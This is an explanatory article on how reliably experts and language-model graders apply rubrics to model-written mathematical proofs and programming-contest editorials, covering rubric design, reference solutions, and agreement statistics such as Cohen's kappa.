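# Reliability of rubric-based grading of reasoning in model-written solutions

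## What is graded, and what makes a grade reliable

In rubric-based grading of reasoning, a grader reads a solution written by a language model and judges it against a rubric, a stated set of criteria with a limited choice of answers or points for each. Exam markers have long graded students' work in much the same way. Researchers now apply the method to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because these models write fluent solutions to hard problems, and fluency is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. Researchers have closely studied two kinds of text, mathematical proofs and explanations of how to solve programming contest problems.

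### Contest problems and editorials

Entrants in a programming contest write programs to solve problems. Each problem has a statement in ordinary language, a description of the input and output, a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, and limits on input size, running time and memory. The organisers keep the rest of the problem's material secret. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, the file specification of a contest-judging platform, requires every problem to include secret test data and example programs from the judges, some correct and some deliberately wrong.

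*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical problem in full, "Arts and Computing Students", from a 2025 course contest at the National University of Singapore. There are 2N seats in a row, grouped into N adjacent pairs. Each seat holds a computing student, an arts student or nobody, and a student beside an empty seat may shift into it. The program must decide whether the students can move so that every computing student shares a pair with an arts student, and print such an arrangement if one exists. N can be as large as 200,000, and the program has one second to run. That is too little time to compare every student with every other, which could take about 80 billion comparisons, but enough for a single pass along the row, which takes a few hundred thousand steps.

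When a contestant submits a program, the judging system runs it on the secret tests and returns a verdict. "Accepted" means the program passed every test file. According to *INFORMATION FOR CONTESTANTS* from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the system stops at the first error and reports only that one. ICPC's *Judging Notes* define the two most common failures. "Wrong Answer" means the output was incorrect or badly formatted, and "Time Limit Exceeded" means the program ran too long on at least one test.

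An editorial explains in plain language how to solve a problem, without giving the code. The person who set or tested the problem usually writes it for contestants to read afterwards. The editorial for Arts and Computing Students uses the fact that students who can only shift into a neighbouring seat never overtake each other, so their order stays fixed. Let f(i) be the smallest number of seat pairs that can hold the first i students. If student i shares a pair with student i − 1, which is allowed unless both study computing, then f(i) = f(i − 2) + 1. If student i sits alone, which only an arts student may do, then f(i) = f(i − 1) + 1. The program takes the smaller of the permitted values at each step and answers yes if the final one is at most N. In the first sample, the students stand in the order C, A, A, A, C with three pairs of seats. The recurrence gives three, with the students seated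 as CA, A alone, AC, so the answer is yes.

### Why graders read the text

A verdict is objective and easy to obtain, but it covers the plan and the coding together. Two of the editorials that Hadhoud and colleagues collected show why this is a problem. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote both editorials and then wrote a program from each. For a problem called Hungry Piplups, its plan directly simulated the process in the problem statement, rereading up to a million records for each of several thousand queries. This method was correct but far too slow. For Keep the Ordering, its plan matched the official one, but the program was too slow because it converted numbers to text at every check. Both programs received the verdict Time Limit Exceeded, although only the first needed a different plan.

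The same researchers measured how common the second kind of failure is by giving models the official editorial before they wrote any code. Across 19 models and 83 problems, the average share solved on the first submission rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. For OpenAI's GPT-5 it rose from 67.5% to 83.1%. A correct plan helped a good deal, but on average the models still failed on most problems. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a gap in the same direction on 200 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, with editorials typically scoring up to 20 points higher than code. A language model marked those editorials, so the size of the gap depends on how well it marked them.

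Experts can also infer reasoning errors from a failed program. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), medalists from international programming olympiads reviewed line by line 125 rejected submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the humans and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation, a difference that a table of verdicts would have hidden almost completely.

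An accepted program also does not guarantee a sound plan. Zhang and colleagues observed that the official tests for some AtCoder problems miss edge cases, so wrong programs can pass.

The evidence is starker in mathematics, where the final answer is the verdict. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to check the proofs accompanying models' correct answers to contest problems with a numerical or similar answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored similarly on answers alone, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

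Older models did much worse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions that reached the right final answer, 12.5% of those by OpenAI's o1 were correct throughout, and none of those by DeepSeek-R1 were.

Bad reasoning sometimes reaches a good answer by luck. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a high-school student who had to simplify a trigonometric function and prove an inequality about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and worked on the wrong function from then on. That function happens to have the same minimum as the correct one, −1/2, on the interval in question. An expert gave the solution 2 points out of 14, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified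 the error but gave it 11.

A model can also reach the right answer less accidentally, by remembering it or by making a mistake and quietly correcting it later. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, contains examples of both, and 49.5% of its reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still end at the right answer. Self-corrected traces deserve some leniency because the conclusion follows from the repaired step, but a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell them from traces that reached it by luck.

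### Graders and references

The grader judges a written solution, which may be an editorial or a proof. The grader usually also has a reference solution, a correct solution by an expert, which some papers call the "gold editorial". With the reference, the grader does not have to solve the problem independently. It also supplies facts that are easy to miss, such as how fast an acceptable method has to be. Other methods may also be correct. For example, the official text for Arts and Computing Students gives two, the recurrence above and a greedy method that splits the row at certain points.

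An expert grader is a person who can solve such problems and who applies the rubric. Dekoninck and colleagues, for example, drew their 13 graders from people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. A model grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is a language model that receives the problem, the written solution, the rubric and often the reference, and fills in the same form. Because it can mark thousands of solutions in the time an expert needs for a few, much depends on whether its marks are reliable.

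### Reliability and validity

Trust in a grade depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent gradings give the same result. Validity is how well the grade reflects what it is meant to measure, here the soundness of the reasoning.

Suppose two graders mark ten editorials for Arts and Computing Students. Six are sound, but the other four wrongly assume that a student may move to any empty seat in the row. Both graders skimmed the statement and made the same mistake, so they pass all ten. They agree on every editorial but are wrong about four, and they would probably agree again if they marked the same editorials next month.

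DeepSeek-R1 made this mistake in its editorial for the problem, and the expert commented "Shift ≠ Move". The second sample in the statement shows why the mistake matters. Four arts students and three computing students have four pairs of seats, which would be enough if they could move freely, but no valid seating exists for the order in which they stand.

A faulty reference can do the same damage on a larger scale. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a program checks each answer against a stored one. This check is perfectly consistent, so repeating it would not reveal an error in a problem or its stored answer. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports an error in the statement of one public problem and adds that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath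 Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more. Errors therefore affected 42% of the set's 350 problems, the figure given in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

The dependence in the other direction is firmer. If two graders disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement does put a ceiling on validity. Dekoninck and colleagues used this to estimate how often their experts erred. Two experts graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs with probability p, and the errors are independent, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

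0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%.

The error estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two experts err independently. Most of the disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error in the proof, and an error subtle enough to escape one careful reader is more likely than average to escape another. If both experts had missed the same flaw in 5% of the proofs, the agreement rate could still be 90.4%, but each expert's true error rate would be close to 10%. Agreement figures are therefore best read as giving a lower bound on error, and correcting for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, doesn't remove this problem.

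### The 22-editorial study

Later sections return repeatedly to a small study in *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud and colleagues, January 2026), because it applies a detailed rubric to editorials and publishes every grade. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an editorial for all 11 problems of the Singapore contest. Each model then wrote a program from each of its own editorials, so all 22 editorials have a grade that can be compared with the program's verdict.

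One expert, an International Olympiad in Informatics medalist who had also competed in the ICPC World Finals, graded all the editorials. The expert did not know which model had written each one, so a model's reputation could not affect its grade. The expert had the reference solution and recorded whether each editorial understood the problem, what algorithm it described, and whether that algorithm was correct. If the algorithm was incorrect, the expert also diagnosed the error and rated its severity. The expert judged fifteen editorials correct and seven incorrect, and DeepSeek-R1 had written five of the incorrect ones.

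Gemini 3 Pro then graded editorials with the same rubric. The researchers chose it partly because it was not among the 19 models under test. They compared its labels with the expert's on the 22 editorials, then used it to grade the editorials of all 19 models on all 83 problems, nearly 1,600 texts. Confidence in the full set of labels therefore depends on a sample about one-seventieth its size.

With only one expert grading, nobody can tell how often a second would have given different grades, and when Gemini 3 Pro's grade differs from the expert's, there is no independent way to decide which is wrong. Hadhoud and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that very few people are qualified and that the grading can take several hours. Larger projects have used more experts. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, the organisers recruited 48 experts, gave each problem to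 two of them where possible, and sent disagreements to a third.

All 22 editorials come from one contest, and some rubric questions apply only to the incorrect ones. The study's findings on the severity of errors are based on seven cases, so changing a single grade shifts the result by about 14 percentage points.

Using only one reference solution per problem is a smaller concern. A grader who relies on the reference may mark down a valid method because it is different. To guard against this, the rubric has a separate label for correct editorials that use another method, and the expert applied it to four of the fifteen. This does not show whether a model grader would accept other methods as readily.

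Finally, the models that wrote the editorials are no longer current. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, under a standard that gave no points to a proof with an essential step missing. Those are proofs and the 22 texts are editorials, but the result is still a clear advance on DeepSeek-R1. The share of wrong plans in the study, seven in 22, should therefore not be taken as a description of today's systems. The study's findings about grading may last longer, but stronger models probably make fewer mistakes and ones that are harder to find, and a grader who did well on the editorials of 2025 has not yet shown the ability to find those.

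## Writing the rubric

Researchers have written quite different rubrics for similar work. Hadhoud and colleagues assessed editorials with a diagnostic form that produces labels but no total score. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate seven-point marking scheme for the proofs of each competition problem. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) grades research-level proofs with a four-level progress score and eight true-or-false marks.

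### A form for editorials

The form that Hadhoud and colleagues gave their expert begins with the editorial's understanding of the problem. The expert records whether the editorial states a wrong detail that changes the problem's meaning, and whether it leaves out a constraint or subtlety that matters. Both answers are yes or no, and a yes needs a note on whether the detail was explicit or implicit. The expert then rates irrelevant or misleading additions as none, minor or major. Finally, the expert rates how hard the problem is to understand, from 0 to 5. This rating describes the problem, so it should be the same for every editorial on it.

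Next the grader describes the algorithm in both the model's editorial and the reference solution, giving each one or more tags from a list of eleven and a summary of about 40 words. The tags name broad techniques such as "greedy" or "dynamic programming", and they were poor evidence of correctness. The tags for DeepSeek-R1's editorials matched the reference on 6 of 11 problems, and those for GPT-5's matched on 7. Both models' editorials for Easygoing Workplace were correct even though their tags differed from the reference. GPT-5's editorial for Dependency Flood had the right tags but a wrong algorithm.

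The last part is the verdict on the algorithm as the editorial describes it, correct or incorrect under the problem's limits. For a correct one, the grader says whether the method is the same as the reference or different. For an incorrect one, the grader picks one of four causes:

| Cause | Meaning | Example on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | The main idea cannot solve the full problem | Treating a graph problem as one about sequences |
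| Correct algorithm, incorrect approach | The idea is sound but a mistake in the reasoning breaks it | A binary search that never converges |
| Suboptimal but correct | The answers are right but the method needs too much time or memory | About n² steps where n log n are required |
| Suboptimal and wrong | The method is both too slow and unsuitable | Brute force where a fast greedy method is required |

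The grader also rates the severity of the failure as completely wrong, major edits needed or minor edits needed.

Each cause comes with the verdict that a program based on the editorial would probably receive, such as Wrong Answer or Time Limit Exceeded. Researchers can therefore check a diagnosis by running the program and comparing its verdict with the predicted one.

The rubric has no field for the argument that the algorithm works. The prompt told the models to explain why their solution was correct, and the official editorial for Arts and Computing Students warns against coding a greedy method before justifying it. Yet an editorial with a correct algorithm is labelled "correct" even if its justification is worthless. That may be acceptable for a plan that somebody will code and test, but not for a proof, which consists entirely of its argument.

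### A marking scheme for one proof

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a dataset of 145 problems from six mathematics competitions with three model-written proofs for each problem. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, the scale most of these competitions use. Every problem has its own marking scheme, and the one for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how these schemes work.

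The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It first reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. Leaving out one root at a time then gives n different divisors of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients cannot be zero, so the zeros fall into only n − 2 positions, and two of the divisors must have a zero in the same place. Let Q be the polynomial built from the roots these two divisors share, with coefficients b₀, b₁ and so on. If the common zero is at position m, and the two divisors differ in the roots −r₁ and −r₂, then

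r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0.

Because r₁ ≠ r₂, both bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are zero. The proof then follows from the lemma that a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct cannot have two neighbouring zero coefficients.

The scheme awards points for four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 and set it up, or fully prove the case k = 1 | 1 |
| Show that two divisors have a zero in the same position | 2 |
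| Deduce that Q has two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove the lemma | 2, or 1 for a partial proof |

The rubric then gives at most 6 points to a proof that does not justify the reduction, at most 5 to one with a flawed lemma, and at most 3 to one that stops after the second checkpoint. A proof with a minor gap, such as never using r₁ ≠ r₂, loses a point. The rubric gives no points for an unjustified claim that a special case is enough, the bare statement of a theorem, work on specific examples only, or the remark that P(0) ≠ 0 makes the roots nonzero. Fluent models can easily produce such material without getting closer to a proof.

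Of the three caps, only the one for a flawed lemma changes the score that addition gives. A proof that is complete except for a partly proved lemma adds up to 6, but falls to 5 if the grader calls the lemma flawed. The scheme doesn't define the boundary between "partial" and "flawed", so two careful graders could reasonably differ by a point.

### A progress score with eight marks

Schmitt and colleagues assembled 77 problems at or near research level. A mathematician working in the field wrote each problem and also grades the models' solutions to it against a sample solution. The main grade is 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution. One problem is to find a closed formula for the number of certain graphs. GPT-5 gave one and got 3, while xAI's Grok 4 gave an expression that still contained a long sum and got 2.

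The grader also marks four kinds of mistake: flawed logic, references to theorems or papers that do not exist, calculation errors, and fundamental misunderstandings of a concept. Four more marks record whether the solution identifies what needs proving, reaches the correct result, shows creative insight, and would help someone learning the topic. Each mark can be "True", "False" or "Not Sure". Graders agree much more often about whether the result is correct than about flawed logic or insight.

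The progress score is not the sum of the marks, so a solution can contain a calculation error and still count as major progress. Graders also in effect write a small rubric for each problem as they grade, by keeping notes on how they apply the categories, for instance that errors with matrices count as calculation errors and errors of theory as logic errors.

| | Editorial form | Marking scheme | Progress score and marks |
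|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hadhoud and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Schmitt and colleagues |
| Result | Labels, no total | Total from 0 to 7 | Score from 0 to 3, plus eight marks |
| Criteria | Same for every problem | Specific to each problem | Same for every problem |
| Treatment of errors | Cause and severity | Caps and deductions | Four kinds of mistake |
| Other valid methods | Separate label | Equal credit at the grader's discretion | Left to the grader |

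### One score or several

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three degrees of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements. The 0–3 progress score is holistic, the eight marks beside it are close to atomic, and the olympiad scheme is analytic with a total.

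Ranking models requires an overall score, which also lets the grader weigh qualities that a list of criteria leaves out. Separate criteria show what went wrong and give graders who disagree something specific to discuss. Measurements only partly support the idea that separate criteria also make grading more consistent by giving graders simpler questions.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) varied the rubric given to two model graders, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The models graded student essays and model responses to instructions, all of which people had already scored. The researchers measured agreement with the human scores by Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order each pair of texts and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

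On the responses to instructions, GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.536 with a single score from 1 to 5. With a list of yes-or-no questions, it reached 0.464 when it answered each in a separate request and only 0.167 when it answered them all at once. Llama's figures for the same three methods were 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166. When the models answered all the questions together, they tended strongly to answer "yes". So a detailed rubric can make a model grader worse if the grader completes it in a single request, which would be the cheapest way to fill in a form like the one for editorials.

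The essay results were less consistent. On the essay task with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting a judgement helps when the overall one is complex. But on the same task, Llama agreed with people less on every criterion (tau between 0.477 and 0.559) than on the overall score (0.576). These comparisons are rough because the human scores for the whole essay and for each criterion come from different datasets.

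Wording and examples made a clearer difference. An edited essay rubric with more context and one example each of a high, medium and low score, used with a separate request for each criterion, raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria. The gain over the version that graded all criteria at once ranged from almost nothing to 0.115, on word choice. Llama improved on some criteria and got worse on others. On the responses to instructions, adding examples to GPT-4o's separate questions raised tau only from 0.464 to 0.471. Those examples came from other instructions, while the example essays answered the same question as the essay being graded. A worked example probably helps a grader most when it concerns the same problem. Both models are old, and how well an essay reads is more subjective than whether a proof holds, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer models or to grading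 proofs.

### General or problem-specific criteria

General criteria make results comparable across problems. Researchers can count how often models miss a constraint over 83 contest problems only if "missed a constraint" means the same thing each time. They can also apply general criteria to new problems without writing new ones.

A general rubric leaves the grader to work out what it means for the problem at hand. To place a solution on a scale from no progress to full progress, the grader has to decide how much of the difficulty lies in each step, and two experts may well disagree. A reference solution doesn't settle this. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on marking law exams, describes a German trial in which 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 scripts. They all had the model solution but no points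 scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between model and human graders more than anything else does. The underlying studies measure agreement in different ways and seldom report how well the human graders agreed with each other. Still, the conclusion fits the results for proofs, where a marking scheme helps a model grader more than a reference solution does.

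Ma and colleagues had o3 grade the same proofs with a different scheme for each problem, either a new one from the model that wrote the original or one from another model. In both cases, o3's scores moved further from the experts'. A scheme is one of several possible ways to divide seven points over a proof. Graders who share a scheme agree partly because they divide the points the same way, so they will agree on bad scores if the division is bad.

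### Adding and deducting points

A grader can start from zero and add points for progress, or start from full marks and deduct for errors. Adding points suits attempts that stop halfway, while deducting suits a nearly complete proof, where the grader only has to decide how much the gap matters.

When a rubric only adds up points, a proof that lacks an essential step can still score well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose checking for this by calculating the largest share of the points that a response can keep after failing one essential requirement and meeting all the others. This share averaged 95% across 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. Under the olympiad scheme, a proof missing only the reduction can keep 6/7 of the points, or about 86%, and one missing only the lemma can keep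 5/7.

Whether a 5 is too generous for a proof without its lemma depends on what the score is for. Such a proof does not prove the theorem, and under the stricter standard in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* it would get zero. A developer who wants to know whether a model is improving learns more from the 5. Ma and colleagues found some evidence for the finer scale when they had o3 choose the best of 16 proofs. Human experts gave its choices an average of 2.48 points when it labeled proofs only correct or incorrect, and 4.14 when it scored them from 0 to 7. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. The better result also relied on the marking scheme and the median of five gradings, so the scale may not explain all of the gain.

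The weights can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria in expert-written rubrics were essential, then compared those judgments with the points each criterion carried. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. This may be because the rubrics were weighted carelessly, or because GPT-5.5 judges what is essential differently from a professional.

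One false claim early in a proof can make every later line false too, so a grader who deducts points at each false line punishes the same mistake several times. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids this but lets the examiner decide how much weight to give an error that follows from an earlier one. Ma and colleagues found that counting one flaw twice was a common reason their model grader scored proofs too low. Caps avoid this problem because they do not accumulate, so the limit for a flawed lemma is still 5 however many consequences it has.

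### Credit for other methods

A rubric that gave all its points for the recurrence in Arts and Computing Students would give none to an editorial that uses the greedy method. Graders who match solutions strictly to the rubric are easier to check and probably more consistent, but they partly measure how closely a solution resembles the reference.

Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference for the expected route, "rather than a rigid checklist", and to give valid alternatives appropriate credit. They also tested two versions of this instruction on model graders. The flexible version allowed the model to award an alternative argument the same points as the matching checkpoint. Under the strict version, the model had to follow the scheme literally and penalise any departure.

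| Model grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Kendall's tau, flexible | Kendall's tau, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The strict wording lowered every model's scores by an average of about 0.3 or 0.4 points on the 0–7 scale. This brought Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had been too generous, closer to the experts, but it made o3, which had been about right, too harsh. All three became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Ma and colleagues infer that the strongest grader can handle flexibility while weaker ones need firmer guidance. A simpler reading is that the strict wording seems to have lowered scores without helping the models tell better proofs from worse ones. A flexible instruction with a correction for generosity might serve the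 weaker models better.

Flexible grading requires a grader who can verify an unfamiliar argument, and the three rubrics help least with this. The editorial form does have a label for a correct but different method, so someone can check those cases later. According to Nagl, no study of automatic graders for legal answers has tested them on defensible alternative solutions.

### Who should write it

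Writing a marking scheme for every problem takes experts a great deal of time, so Ma and colleagues had a model write the schemes. The model received each problem and its human-written solutions, and produced the conditions for gaining or losing points and a list of trivial steps that earn no points. Experts rated the schemes from several candidate set-ups, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality.

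The experts did not rate the scheme as sound for about 22 problems, which account for about 65 of the 435 proofs. They were free to depart from the scheme, which will have limited the harm, but a model grader that follows its instructions closely has less protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes and a third of the proofs, so the schemes could suit its own way of arguing, although this is less likely because it worked from human solutions.

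*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences, selected because they are hard to judge. Many are hard because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each instruction, two people independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Model graders then chose the better response with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one.

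| Model grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own, on a test where guessing would give 50%. The gap was also large in the two areas closest to written solutions. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 59.0% with its own rubric to 88.2% with the human one on coding, and from 65.2% to 84.4% on science and mathematics.

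Generating more rubrics did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed at around 57%, whereas two criteria picked at random from the human list raised it to 75.4%. The models' lists were often long, but five automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of what each method wrote matched no human criterion. These extra criteria are not necessarily wrong, but in a sample of them 13.7% were both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human criteria.

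One instruction asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it, but the model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. Many contest problems are hard because of a similar unstated condition, and a model that overlooks the condition when solving a problem may overlook it again when writing the rubric.

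The two studies don't conflict, because the models worked from different material. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complete solutions and mainly had to divide them into steps, while the models in RubricBench had only the instruction and had to infer what mattered. CheckEval, the method that recovered most of the human criteria, also started from general criteria written by people. The sensible arrangement is for a model to draft the scheme from an expert's solution and for an expert to correct it before grading starts.

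Even with human rubrics, the graders misjudged at least about 15% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code, and the model flagged that a response lacked it but still ranked that response higher for its better explanation. In another, the model counted the satisfied criteria, weighting them equally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rubrics should specify which criteria are binding, as the caps in the olympiad scheme do.

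### Common faults

Aich and colleagues' Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT) lists nine ways a rubric can fail. The first three in the table make grades inconsistent, and the other six make them measure the wrong thing. The examples show these faults in rubrics for written solutions.

| Fault | Possible example in grading solutions |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The proof is elegant" |
| Ungrounded verification | "All cited theorems exist", with no source to check them against |
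| Several requirements in one | "States the algorithm and its running time" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing on whether the justification holds |
| Misalignment | Points for the final answer when the task is a proof |
| Rigidity | Requiring a recurrence where a greedy method also works |
| Redundancy | Two criteria that penalise the same false lemma |
| Hackability | Points for naming relevant theorems |
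| Miscalibrated weighting | More points for the setup than for the main step |

To test whether these faults can be detected, Aich and colleagues introduced them into 60 expert-written rubrics, leaving out the weighting fault at first. A statistical classifier identified the fault in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which read each rubric and named the fault, was correct in 56.7%, and recognised an undamaged rubric as sound only 18% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with its original, which the model did not see and which nobody has when writing a new rubric. But the model's tendency to find fault with good rubrics matters to anyone who plans to have a model review a marking scheme.

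Model reviewers also disagree with each other. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models look for an earlier version of these faults in 1,135 criteria that physicians had written for medical answers. The share of criteria they flagged as combining several requirements ranged from 11.4% to 29.6% across models. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. The same models agreed much more closely on grades when they applied the criteria to answers, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88.

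Dixit and Hosseini also measured how combining several requirements in one criterion affects scores. They split each combined criterion into parts, divided its points equally among them, and graded the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100, and splitting "all of the following" criteria raised them by about 19. The ranking of six models under the same grader did not change.

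A combined criterion is sometimes justified, though. The first checkpoint of the olympiad scheme gives its point for either the general reduction or a full proof of the case k = 1. If this were split into two half-point criteria, a complete proof would lose half a point for omitting a special case it did not need.

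## Measuring how far graders agree

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. When Hadhoud and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with their expert, the two agreed on whether the algorithm was correct for 18 of the 22 editorials, a raw agreement of 0.818. This is less impressive than it looks, because a grader who marked every editorial correct without reading it would have agreed with the expert on 15 of them, or 0.682.

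For proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports a baseline for agreement alongside the results of five language models. Each model graded 200 olympiad proofs that human experts had already scored. Fewer than a third of the proofs had passed, so failing every proof would match the experts' grades 71.5% of the time. The weakest model agreed with them 79.5% of the time.

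### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall proportions of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is therefore the graders' improvement over chance agreement, as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement. It is 0 when a grader gives every item the same answer, and negative when graders agree less often than chance would predict.

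Hadhoud and colleagues give a kappa of 0.611 for the correctness of the algorithm but do not print the counts behind it. The published figures are enough to reconstruct them. The expert judged 15 editorials correct and 7 incorrect, and there were four disagreements. Those four can split between the two possible directions in five ways, and only one of the five gives 0.611:

| | Gemini 3 Pro: correct | Gemini 3 Pro: incorrect | Total |
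|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: correct | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Expert: incorrect | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 22 |

By chance, both would say "correct" with probability 15/22 × 13/22, and both would say "incorrect" with probability 7/22 × 9/22. Adding the two gives

pₑ = (15 × 13 + 7 × 9) / 22² = 258/484 = 0.533

κ = (0.818 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533) = 0.611

The table also shows that Gemini 3 Pro was the stricter grader, since the expert accepted three of the four editorials they disagreed on. Kappa does not capture this difference, because it would be the same if the two graders swapped places.

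Researchers often describe kappa using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. A kappa of 0.611 only just counts as substantial. Kappa would have been 0.53 if Gemini 3 Pro had rejected one more of the editorials that the expert accepted, and 0.70 if it had rejected one fewer.

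### The uncertainty from 22 editorials

A simple approximation to the standard error of kappa is

SE = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ) = 0.082 / 0.467 = 0.176

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.611, or roughly 0.27 to 0.96. That range covers everything from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a fuller formula that accounts for the uncertainty in pₑ. Using it here changes only the upper end of the interval, to 0.95. Both formulas assume a large sample, and in small ones they tend to give intervals that are too narrow. When Gwet simulated graders grading 20 items, about 95% of which had the same true answer, the fuller formula gave a variance for kappa that was about a fifth of its real value. The editorials are less skewed toward one answer,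 so the error here is probably smaller.

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items. Estimating kappa to within ±0.1 would take about 260 editorials with the same mix of answers.

Even that may be optimistic, because the 22 editorials cover only 11 problems, two for each. If a problem is confusing, the graders may disagree about both of its editorials, and the second disagreement then adds little information. Grayzel had the same difficulty with 200 proofs of only 30 problems. The usual way to get an interval without a formula is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic on each. Grayzel repeated the comparisons between models by drawing whole problems instead of single proofs, and the main conclusions held.

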